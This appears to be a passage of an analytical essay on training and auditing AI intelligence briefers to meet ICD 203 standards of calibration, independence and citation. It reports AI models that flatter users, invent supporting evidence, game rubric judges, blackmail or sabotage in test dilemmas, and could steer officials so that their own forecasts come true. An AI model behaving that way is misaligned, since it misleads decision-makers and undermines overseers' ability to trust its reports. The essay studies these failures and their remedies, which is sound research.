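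People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, while general-purpose models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with such models to save money could therefore make an AI adviser more likely to agree with the minister.

Reward models can learn these habits from small imbalances in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of two answers used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it. These choices don't show whether people liked the list itself or the better-organised thinking that often comes with one.

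Training can also favour vague answers over bold ones. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness, often because they preferred several broad claims to a few specific ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may go unpenalised because they are harder to prove wrong. So a briefer could learn to write "The port may face disruption, and officials should monitor events closely", which sounds helpful but makes no forecast that anyone could score.

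Correcting a preference for long answers can create the opposite fault. The older DeBERTa model favoured long answers, but several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that the danger is general, because reward models rely on several overlapping signs of quality and training pressure can shift from one to another.

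The same paper cites a more worrying result by Wen and colleagues, who found that models trained on human preferences learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented or cherry-picked. Human approval rose, while correctness barely changed. Asking raters to reward well-supported answers may therefore produce only the appearance of support. For example, an invented claim that the neighbour had closed the port in "seven of nine earlier disputes" would look better supported than an admission that the model had no record of past closures, unless the rater looked for the disputes.

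### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also choose between models by their scores on standard tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that these tests encourage bluffing even when no rater's taste is involved. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while answering "I don't know" gives it none.

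Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions that answer could still score below a passable one containing false claims. They compare models to students who are always sitting an exam and never learn, as people do outside school, that a confident mistake can be embarrassing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, gives an example from a test of factual knowledge:

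| | Right | Wrong | Didn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy alone puts o4-mini two points ahead of the other model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Both models are old, but the scoring problem doesn't depend on which models are tested.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points. (The paper says 2, apparently by mistake.) Over 100 questions, o4-mini would score 24 − 225 = −201 and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 78 = −56. The models hadn't been told about such a penalty and might have answered differently if they had.

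The penalty has a counterpart in the minister's budget. Rerouting the grain costs 7 million dollars and avoids a 10 million loss if the port closes, so a correct warning saves her 3 million. If the port stays open, she has wasted 7 million. A wrong warning therefore costs her 7/3, or about 2.3, times as much as a correct one saves. The formula gives the same ratio for a target of 70%, which is her threshold for rerouting.

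The argument needs some adjustment for forecasts, because an AI briefer shouldn't answer "I don't know" whenever the future is uncertain. A test that recorded only whether the model had picked the right outcome would treat forecasts of 60% and 95% alike, since both put the chance of closure above 50%. It would do nothing to counter raters who preferred 95%. The Brier score would counter them, because it penalises a confident mistake more heavily than a cautious one.

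Kalai and colleagues demonstrate the incentive to guess but don't measure how much of models' guessing it causes. They make a good case that adding a few tests of honesty won't help much if developers continue to compete on tests that penalise honesty.

### Do officials share these tastes?

The best evidence on officials suggests that they are more suspicious of AI than raters' choices would imply. It comes from a British study of AI and strategic decision-making by Hughes and colleagues, which the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned. The study drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 participants, and on an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to an invented threat to an election using the output of a fictional AI system.

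They scrutinised the AI's findings much more closely than they usually do other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning they couldn't interpret, and some asked for details of its training and testing. One felt unable to decide because they knew so little about AI. A record of the system's past accuracy might have answered that concern, but a bolder forecast wouldn't have.

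But Hughes and colleagues also describe readers who have little time and are expected to take confidence ratings in finished assessments at face value. One participant thought a report had gone wrong if its reader needed any skill to interpret it. Officials value comparisons, trends and figures, yet Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson struggled with statistics and graphs as prime minister. A minister who reads an AI's estimate in an ordinary ministry paper may therefore not scrutinise it as the officials did in the exercise. Those officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful.

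The hostage-rescue experiment described earlier, in which percentages made officials more cautious than words did, is also evidence against the idea that people simply prefer boldness. However, it compared ways of expressing a probability, not justified forecasts with exaggerated ones.

Studies of the general public have found mixed effects of confident advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt surer of their own decisions when the AI was more certain, but only by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer in a question-answering task, and that the effect of confidence depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanation.

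People also don't always like the most confident style. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people judged 40 claims before and after receiving advice in different rhetorical styles. They did not prefer the "Oracle" style to more contemplative ones, and the most popular style offered an alternative framing. But every style made people more confident, including those that didn't make them more accurate. A rater who felt surer after reading a draft could easily rate it higher for that reason.

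Explanations can have the same effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, then saw an AI's answer, and finally read its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy fell from 49.8% to 48.8%. People who were more confident at the start were less likely to accept an answer that contradicted theirs. Similarly, a minister who had already told parliament that the port would close might be hard to persuade with a forecast of 60%, however well the briefer explained it.

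This study also suggests the best argument for exaggeration, which is that stronger wording might help people who underuse good advice. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and participants would have done much better by accepting its answers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which presenting an AI as more confident than it was improved people's accuracy.

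Overstating an AI's confidence could work where the only choice is whether to accept its answer, and where the AI is usually better than the person. A minister has to compare a probability with a cost, and a briefer that told her 95% to make sure she listened would lead her to act when the real estimate didn't justify it. She might also learn to discount its warnings, and then ignore a 95% forecast that was justified. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* reports a better approach, which starts with a calibrated model and then adjusts for how people weigh probabilities when making decisions. Under ICD 203, a briefer would still have to show the minister the unadjusted estimate.

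### Pressure from the platform

Restraint could erode even if no rater or official wanted false certainty. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Edmondson argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, describes the pressure as structural, not intentional, and thinks it rarely shows up as an immediate error.

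Suppose the trade ministry's software gives most prominence to the briefings that officials finish reading. Short, definite briefings would rise to the top, and analysts who wanted readers would copy them. If the operator also trained the AI briefer on those reading figures, it would learn to write this way even faster. The briefings would become overconfident without anyone having asked for that, and each might look acceptable on its own.

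Edmondson argues that these systems select for certain kinds of work but does not measure how much they do so. The Cipher Brief makes the related point that very polished graphics can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports. A map with the port coloured solid red could make an event look certain even if the text carefully puts its likelihood at 60%. The article recommends that agencies show uncertainty in dashboards and maps, as they already do in text.

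### Clear answers and false certainty

Draft A gives a higher probability than Draft B and, unlike Draft B, tells the minister what to do. Raters might like it for either reason, and only some of what they like conflicts with the standards.

| What a rater may want | Position under ICD 203 | In the port case |
|---|---|---|
| The main point first | Required | The answer opens with the 60% forecast. |
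| Relevance to the decision | Required | It says that the notice is due before she has to choose. |
| A definite judgment | Required | It says "likely (about 60%)", not "the situation remains fluid". |
| More certainty than the evidence supports | Not allowed | It says 95% on the strength of one unconfirmed report. |
| An order to act | Not allowed if it promotes a policy | It says "Act now". |

Helpful answers and careful ones therefore conflict much less than people suppose. A rater who rejects a page of qualifications with the forecast in its last line is in effect applying the sixth tradecraft standard. ODNI's *ICD 208 Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), a directive about making analysis more useful to customers, also requires products to describe the uncertainty around their judgments. Businesses have adopted similar rules. OODA Loop's *Useful Standards for Corporate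 Intelligence* (2020) advises analysts to put their main conclusions first and explain the "so what" and "what's next".

Caveats can help people make decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which explanations helped people most when they showed where and why an AI might fail. "The notice next week could move this estimate to 90% or 30%" is a caveat of that kind. It is also the most practical sentence in the briefing, because it shows the minister the value of waiting.

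The Cipher Brief concedes that some tension remains. Analysis that arrives in time for a decision may have to omit sources that a slower paper would have checked. The briefer can admit that the work was hurried, but time pressure does not justify the jump from 60% to 95%.

An operator could test what raters are rewarding by adding Draft C, which keeps the 60% forecast but is as short and clear as Draft A. It might say, "Closure is likely (about 60%), but next week's notice will tell you much more, and you can still reroute at the same price after reading it." Suppose that 0.50 of Draft A's 0.62 advantage came from its clarity and 0.12 from the higher number. Draft C would then lose to Draft A by only 53% to 47%, and better writing would have removed most of the problem. If Draft C still lost by 65% to 35%, the raters would be rewarding false certainty or the order to act, and the operator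 would have to change how the drafts were judged.

### Expert raters and later ratings

Expert raters could help, depending on what they are expert in. A specialist on the neighbouring country who had time to check might notice an invented history of port closures, which would help with the false evidence that Wen and colleagues found. But nobody can look up the true probability of closure, and specialists have biases of their own. The intelligence analysts in one experiment described earlier confused likelihood with confidence, much as other participants did.

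A rater trained in the tradecraft standards can see, without knowing anything about the port, that a 95% forecast based on one anonymous official's remark is badly supported. They could also reject Draft A for failing to mention an alternative explanation. Such a rater would probably reverse the preference between the two drafts, because their instructions would no longer be to choose the one that seemed better.

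Raters who waited for the outcome would still favour the exaggerated forecast if they simply chose the draft that gave the higher probability to what happened. The port has a 60% chance of closing, so they would choose Draft A in 60% of such comparisons. The Bradley–Terry gap would be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is smaller than before but still in Draft A's favour. The same would happen with any event that was more likely than not.

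The delay helps only if the rating reflects the size of the error. Draft A's Brier score is better than Draft B's by about 0.16 if the port closes, but worse by about 0.54 if it stays open. On average, Draft B's score is better by about 0.12.

Raters could reach the same conclusion without a formula if they judged forecasts in batches. Of 100 events that a briefer rated at 95%, about five should fail to happen. If each really had a 60% chance, about 40 would not happen, and even a casual reader would notice that.

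Practice of this kind might also improve raters' judgment of new drafts, before the outcomes are known. An operator could adapt the task in *Learning to Trust* (2026), in which people learn to use an AI's reported confidence to predict whether its answer is right. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, and some participants had a version that was more often right when it reported low confidence. The task typically took about nine minutes, so an operator could quickly test whether raters who had completed it still favoured "95%, act now".

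## How could the norms be trained into a model?

An operator who wants the briefer to write Draft B, with its 60% forecast and its reasons, could state the rules in a prompt or train the model on good examples. The operator could also reward the model for following the rules or for forecasting well, or teach it why the rules exist. Each method needs a target, and some of the tradecraft standards provide a much clearer one than others.

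### Stating the standards in a prompt

The easiest method is for the operator to write a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every question. This leaves the model itself unchanged. The operator might tell the model to use ICD 203's probability terms, let retrieved documents override what it learned in training, and work out how old each piece of information is.

Prompts work well for controlling a forecast's wording and layout, but do much less to improve its accuracy. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models and found that most made a negligible difference. Mentioning base rates (how often similar events have happened) helped slightly. Encouraging Bayesian reasoning made forecasts markedly less accurate, although Bayes' theorem is sound. Those models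 are now old, but an operator should still test an instruction that sounds sensible before relying on it.

Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, found no study that systematically tested for this problem with open-source intelligence questions. It found a system that reduced political bias in its reports by having the model check each draft for balance. This check is useful, but a balanced report can still lean towards what its reader wants.

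### Fine-tuning on good products

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples. Here the examples would be officials' questions, each paired with the source documents and a product that reviewers had graded highly. Training makes the text of each product more probable by minimising:

loss = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + …]

This formula doesn't depend on whether a port closed. If an example contains "likely (about 60%)", reproducing that figure lowers the model's loss equally whether or not the analyst judged it well. The model can also lower its loss by learning that such products usually contain a sentence about confidence, a paragraph about alternatives and a figure between 55% and 80%. If the analyst used a secret report that isn't among the documents, training rewards the model for stating facts it has no source for.

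An experiment at Anthropic shows that good examples alone may achieve little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from choosing blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI faced a similar temptation and behaved properly, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

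The researchers then produced new examples using a prompt with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI behaved properly in these examples too, but it explained its reasons more often. Training on the best set cut misconduct to about 3%. An operator could use the same technique with a prompt that states ICD 203. The examples should show how the analyst got from one newspaper article to 60%, since finished intelligence products often leave that reasoning out.

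### Rewards from a rubric

A rubric turns the standards into questions about each draft, such as whether it gives a probability and whether it covers what would follow if the main assumption were wrong. A second model, the judge, answers the questions and adds up the points, and training pushes the briefer towards answers that score higher. Unlike raters who pick the draft they prefer, the judge applies fixed criteria.

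Citations suit this method because the judge can compare a claim with the passage cited for it. Suppose a supported claim earns one point, an unsupported one loses three, a claim with no citation loses one, and leaving the claim out earns nothing. If the source has a probability *s* of supporting the claim, the expected reward for making and citing it is:

*s* − 3(1 − *s*) = 4*s* − 3

This is positive only when *s* is above 75%. Below that, the briefer does best to drop the claim. It should likewise have dropped the sentence about earlier closures, which came from neither of its documents.

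A briefer could exploit this reward by adding easy claims, such as "the port is on the coast", to earn a point for each. The operator could prevent that by scoring only the facts that the main judgment depends on. The briefer might also learn which unsupported claims the judge tends to accept. That risk is greater when the judge has to answer a question such as "Does the draft consider a plausible alternative?", because a weak alternative under the right heading may earn full marks.

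A rubric may be more useful for improving examples than for selecting them. In the dataset that Kutasov and colleagues found most efficient, a model reviewed each response against the relevant part of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and then rewrote the response. Misconduct was about 1% after training on the rewritten responses, compared with 19% when the rewriting step was skipped. Rewriting can add reasoning that none of the model's drafts contained, which selecting the best draft cannot do.

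### Rewards from outcomes

For outcome training, the operator collects questions whose outcomes are already known and gives the model only documents from before the outcome. The model states a probability, and its reward is the negative of its Brier score.

The formula given earlier for the expected Brier score comes from weighting the cost of each outcome by its probability. For a forecast *f* and a true chance *p*, the expected cost is:

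*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *f*² − 2*pf* + *p* = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The average penalty is lowest when *f* = *p*, because (*f* − *p*)² is then zero. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For the port, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.3625 for stating 95%.

The difference is 0.1225. Raters gave Draft A, with its 95% forecast, a reward advantage of 0.62 over Draft B. If the developer adds the two rewards together and multiplies the Brier score by a weight *w*, the drafts tie when:

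*w* = 0.62 / 0.1225 ≈ 5

But the model can also write drafts that fall between these two. Suppose the raters' reward rises evenly from 60% to 95%, which is about 1.77 for each full unit of probability. The total reward is then highest at:

*f* = 0.6 + 1.77 / (2*w*)

With a weight of 5, the forecast with the highest reward is about 78%. That is above the minister's 70% threshold, so she would pay to reroute the grain when she shouldn't. A weight of about 18 would lower the forecast to 65%, but no weight would lower it to 60%. It would be better to hide the probability from the raters, have them judge the clarity of the text, and base the reward for the number only on outcomes.

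### Calibration rewards in practice

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to the usual reward for a correct answer. They called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer is right, and receives:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The expected reward is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's true probability.

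The reward for correctness keeps a model from scoring well by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. With the Brier term alone, a model could write "A volcanic eruption will close the port (0%)" and almost always get a perfect score, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average. Under RLCR, the absurd answer scores 0 and the honest one averages 0.36. Not every proper scoring rule works here. With the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no upper limit, the honest answer would average about −0.07, which is lower than the absurd answer's 0.

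Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. In two-thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. The table shows accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

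| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that was right 63% of the time and always claimed to be certain would have a calibration error of 0.37. The usual reward therefore seems to have produced a model that sounded sure of nearly everything. RLCR almost eliminated the error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 21 percentage points, about twice the difference between the briefer's 60% forecast and the minister's 70% threshold.

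In these experiments, training improved calibration more than prompting did. Asking the model trained only for correct answers to analyse its own uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that analysis.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 examples containing written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR. This lowered its calibration error from 0.10 to 0.08, but its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

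Later methods change what the model's confidence has to match. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) separates the reward for accuracy from the reward for confidence, and bases the confidence target partly on the share of the model's attempts at a question that were right. If six out of ten attempts at a factual question succeed, 60% is a sensible target.

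That target doesn't suit the port forecast. If the model predicts in all ten attempts that the port will close, the attempts will all be right or all be wrong, so the target will be 100% or 0%. The method also scores the plain gap between confidence and target instead of the squared gap. For an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% has an average gap of 0.48 and a forecast of 100% has an average gap of 0.40, so the reward would be higher for false certainty.

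### Training on events that could go either way

Even a proper score can produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. A common algorithm called GRPO has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the average reward for those answers from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

Suppose the model writes two forecasts, one giving a 60% chance that a port will close and the other 95%. The 95% forecast scores slightly higher than the other if the port closes and much lower if it doesn't, but dividing by the standard deviation of the scores makes the gain and the loss equal. If the port is more likely to close than not, training then favours the 95% forecast. Raters who picked whichever forecast turned out to be closer would favour it too.

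Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in two experiments that used a logarithmic score. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO pushed forecasts to the lowest or highest figure available, 1% or 99%. They then trained a small language model to predict the results of real gene experiments. Its calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

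*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left out the division and trained a model on real events, using 1,028 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on the news. The model forecast each event on several dates before the outcome was known, and could search only for articles already published on each date. All the forecast dates fell after the original model's release, so it could not have memorised the outcomes.

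The training addressed two sources of error, failing to find relevant evidence and misjudging the evidence found. Suppose the port authority has already published its notice, which would move the 60% estimate to 90% or 30%, but the briefer doesn't open it. If the briefer reports 70%, the average amount it adds to its Brier score compared with the best possible forecast is:

- **Missing evidence:** half of (0.9 − 0.6)² plus half of (0.3 − 0.6)², which is 0.09.
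- **Misreported probability:** (0.7 − 0.6)², which is 0.01.

Perfect calibration would remove only the smaller error. Outcome rewards can also encourage a briefer to look for the notice, which supports ICD 203's requirement to use all available sources. Ye and colleagues tested the evidence-gathering and forecasting steps separately and found that training had improved both.

The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores aren't comparable with those of the Canadian analysts, because many questions had more than two possible outcomes and the scores add up the errors for every option. Giving every option an equal chance would have scored 0.771 and 0.680. The original model was only slightly better than that, while the trained model was clearly better but still far from perfect.

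An operator could also keep training a model on real outcomes as they become known. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes eight consecutive days of such training, during which forecasts improved on a fixed set of 500 questions. However, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that with longer training, models rewarded on outcomes may drift towards forecasts of 0% or 100%. It treats this as a sign that they have stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests stopping the training early.

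Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts doesn't ensure that its reasoning is sound. If the port closes, training reinforces everything that led to a high estimate, including a lucky misreading of the circular about staff leave. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model on a single outcome can lead to reasoning that rationalises the outcome. Training on many events reduces the effect of luck, but a model could still forecast well and explain its forecasts badly.

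The operator should also be careful about training on forecasts whose outcomes the briefer's own advice could affect. If the minister reroutes the grain because of a forecast, the neighbour may drop its threat, and the outcome would count against a forecast that was sound when the briefer made it. A briefer could also improve its score by persuading officials to do things that made its forecasts come true. Training only on questions on which the briefer had advised nobody would avoid both problems.

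### Rewarding what the reader learns

A briefer could correctly state a probability of 60% and still mislead the minister with the surrounding text. Earlier research aimed to address this problem. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The model writes a passage, a reader uses it to make a forecast, and the model is trained to improve that forecast's score under a proper scoring rule.

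In the port example, this would penalise the loose paragraph that presented a cabinet discussion as a plan. If that paragraph led a reader to estimate a 90% probability, the expected penalty would be 0.33, compared with 0.24 for a paragraph that led the reader to estimate 60%.

The method could also reward a briefer for misstating its estimate. If readers lowered every forecast by ten points, a briefer whose actual estimate was 60% would score best by writing 70%. An operator could reduce this incentive by scoring the written probability as well as the reader's forecast.

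### Training on the reasons behind the rules

Examples and rewards cover only the situations that a developer thought to include. Developers can also train a model on explanations, advice and stories that teach why the rules exist, in the hope that it will apply the principles in situations the text doesn't mention. The immediate training objective is usually still to predict the text.

The strongest evidence comes from the later experiments of Kutasov and colleagues. They trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. In the tests, the AI faced the dilemma itself and could act on it. Three million tokens of the advice conversations reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, while training on the test-like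 examples did not improve the audit results.

They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. Training on a large set of these cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

An operator could write similar material for intelligence work. The briefer might advise a junior analyst whose minister has asked for a higher figure, explaining why to keep the estimate at 60% and what evidence would justify changing it. Stories could show how a softened warning misled a government. This extrapolates from experiments on blackmail and sabotage. Refusing to blackmail someone is a fairly clear choice, whereas a forecast can drift from 60% to 69% without any obvious moment of temptation.

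OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from training on documents about aligned and misaligned AI. Documents about misaligned AI worsened the model's behaviour in situations like those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. The choice of documents made no substantial difference on more realistic tests of conversations and tasks.

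The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The later training may also matter. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which its documents had also encouraged, while OpenAI's reasoning training may have been largely unrelated to the values in its documents. If that difference matters, an operator who taught a briefer the purpose of ICD 203 and then trained it mainly to please raters could lose most of the benefit.

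In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May experiments show that values can carry over to a distant situation, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that a developer shouldn't expect this without testing for it. A briefer that stayed independent in practice conversations with a trade minister might not do so when a general asked it to draft a plan.

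### Norms with and without a checkable target

How far training can enforce a standard depends largely on what a developer can check.

| Norm | What training can check | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Whether events given 60% happen about 60% of the time | Whether 60% was right for this port |
| Confidence level | Whether low-confidence forecasts move more when new evidence arrives | Whether the stated reason for the rating is the real one |
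| Citation | Whether the passage supports the claim | Whether the briefer ignored a more important document |
| Independence | Whether the forecast changes when only the minister's preference changes | Whether the forecast was biased from the start |
| Alternatives | Whether the draft gives each one evidence, assumptions and a likelihood | Whether a better explanation is missing |

Developers have no complete set of correct answers for scoring a model's independence, but they can score part of it by measuring sycophancy. The earlier test asks the same question with and without a hint, and the developer could turn it into a reward by penalising the squared difference between the two forecasts. The training would also need cases in which the minister supplied real news, so that the model didn't learn to ignore her altogether.

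Some evidence suggests that training of this general kind can work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten measurable faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods reduced the faults significantly and outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers had developed in up to eight hours. The improvement carried over to tests the agents hadn't used, longer conversations and larger models. But the agents worked on faults that already had public tests, and a test of sycophancy covers only part of independence.

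Gaps like these allow a model to learn to write answers that appear to follow ICD 203 but lack the substance of its standards. It might attach "low confidence" to every forecast because the examples usually did, name an assumption that doesn't affect the conclusion, or offer an alternative so weak that no reader would choose it.

Kutasov and colleagues looked for a similar problem by checking whether models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they had learned more than the words. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. A model trained to brief officials might likewise describe an independent analyst perfectly without behaving like one.

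A developer can make imitation less rewarding by training on pairs of cases that look alike but need different answers. In one version of the port file, the newspaper's source is an unnamed official, while in the other, the cabinet has published a signed closure order. The model should raise both its forecast and its confidence in the second case, and a model that had learned only the layout would not. Another pair could vary the assumption about parliament.

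Reading the model's reasoning is a less dependable check than it used to be. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so its written reasoning may leave out more of what produced the answer.

Considering alternative explanations is the hardest norm to train. Later events can show whether a neighbouring country closed its port, but they may never show whether its cabinet leaked its discussion of the closure as a threat or a minister leaked it to damage a rival. A developer could have specialists on that country write examples that explain why they took one alternative seriously and dropped another, then have other specialists look for explanations the trained model still misses.

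## How could compliance be audited?

An operator who has trained an AI briefer to follow ICD 203 still has to check whether it does. US agencies already grade samples of their analysts' finished products, so the simplest plan would be to grade the AI's products the same way. How much the operator would learn depends on how good the grades are.

### How evaluators grade human products

Each agency reports on its evaluations to ODNI every year. ODNI also reviews products from across the agencies, choosing particular regions or subjects each time, and sends its findings to Congress. An analyst who suspects bias can complain to the ombuds, but reviewers can also find faults that nobody has complained about.

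Evaluators rate a product as poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3) on most of the nine tradecraft standards. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) reports that two evaluators assess each product independently and discuss their marks, and a third checks the result.

The standard on accuracy has its own marks: "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". Evaluators therefore grade how firmly the analyst committed to a judgment, not whether it came true. A forecast of a 95% chance that a port will close could earn the same mark as a forecast of 60%.

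In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Tetlock complained that intelligence agencies had adopted their tradecraft norms on the authority of respected insiders, without testing them systematically. Marcoci and colleagues tested whether different raters give the same report similar scores. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between reports rather than between raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor and 0.60 or more is good.

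In the first experiment, 41 postgraduates had half an hour to study a simplified version of the scale, then rated 27 reports on invented intelligence problems. Three people rated each report, and agreement among the three was 0.29. In the second experiment, 36 other postgraduates first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on marks for a practice report. Agreement among three raters was then 0.61. The correlation between their marks and those of experienced assessors was also 0.61, compared with 0.29 in the first experiment. The typical gap between two raters fell from 5.4 to 4.1 points out of a possible 24.

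The improvement is uncertain because the second experiment used only 13 reports, and the 95% confidence interval for its agreement figure ran from −0.10 to 0.89. People who rated the same report had also practised together, so they may have agreed partly because of an understanding they had reached among themselves. After practice, raters still disagreed substantially about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments and the quality of the logic, which were the main weaknesses of the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

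A later study gives firmer figures. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, trained 15 people for two hours and had every one of them rate the same 64 reports over four days. For one rater working alone, reliability was 0.37. Averaging several raters' scores helped, as a standard formula predicts. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

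*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Raters averaged | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Without the standard on visuals, three raters reached 0.76, almost as good as six raters using the full scale. The raters were humanities postgraduates with experience marking essays, and the reports dealt with self-contained puzzles. Professional evaluators might agree more often, but real products are harder to judge.

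### Faults in the scale

Adding raters can't correct a scale that rewards the wrong things. Participants in the 2019 study complained of "box-ticking", and one felt that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another said a report could score very highly without answering the question. Raters also objected that an analyst who gave a probability without explaining it could get a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks. An AI briefer could learn to exploit all these faults.

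Some standards also cover several things at once, so a product that describes its sources meticulously but says nothing about its methods gets a single mark for both. *help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, a summary by a research group, adds that nobody has established whether the scale measures the quality of reasoning at all. The group has been developing an alternative, the Reasoning Stress Test, in which raters look for particular flaws instead of checking that every virtue is present.

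Adding up the marks can also hide a serious failure. With the eight standards used in these experiments, a report that was excellent on seven and poor on logic would score 21 out of 24, or 88%, even though bad logic could make its conclusion worthless. A better rule might set a minimum for each standard. Marcoci and colleagues tried a scoring system of this kind in their 2018 experiments, and agreement was close to zero without practice and 0.49 with it. The system is more sensible than addition, but a small disagreement about one standard can change a report's whole grade.

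An automated score has the same problems if its designers treat human marks as the right answers. Even a model that measured the true quality of every report perfectly would correlate with one rater's marks at only about √0.37, or 0.6, because so much of the variation in those marks is noise. Its correlation with the average of three raters' marks would be about 0.78. If a model matched a single rater much more closely than 0.6, it would probably have learned that rater's quirks.

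### Scorecards for AI systems

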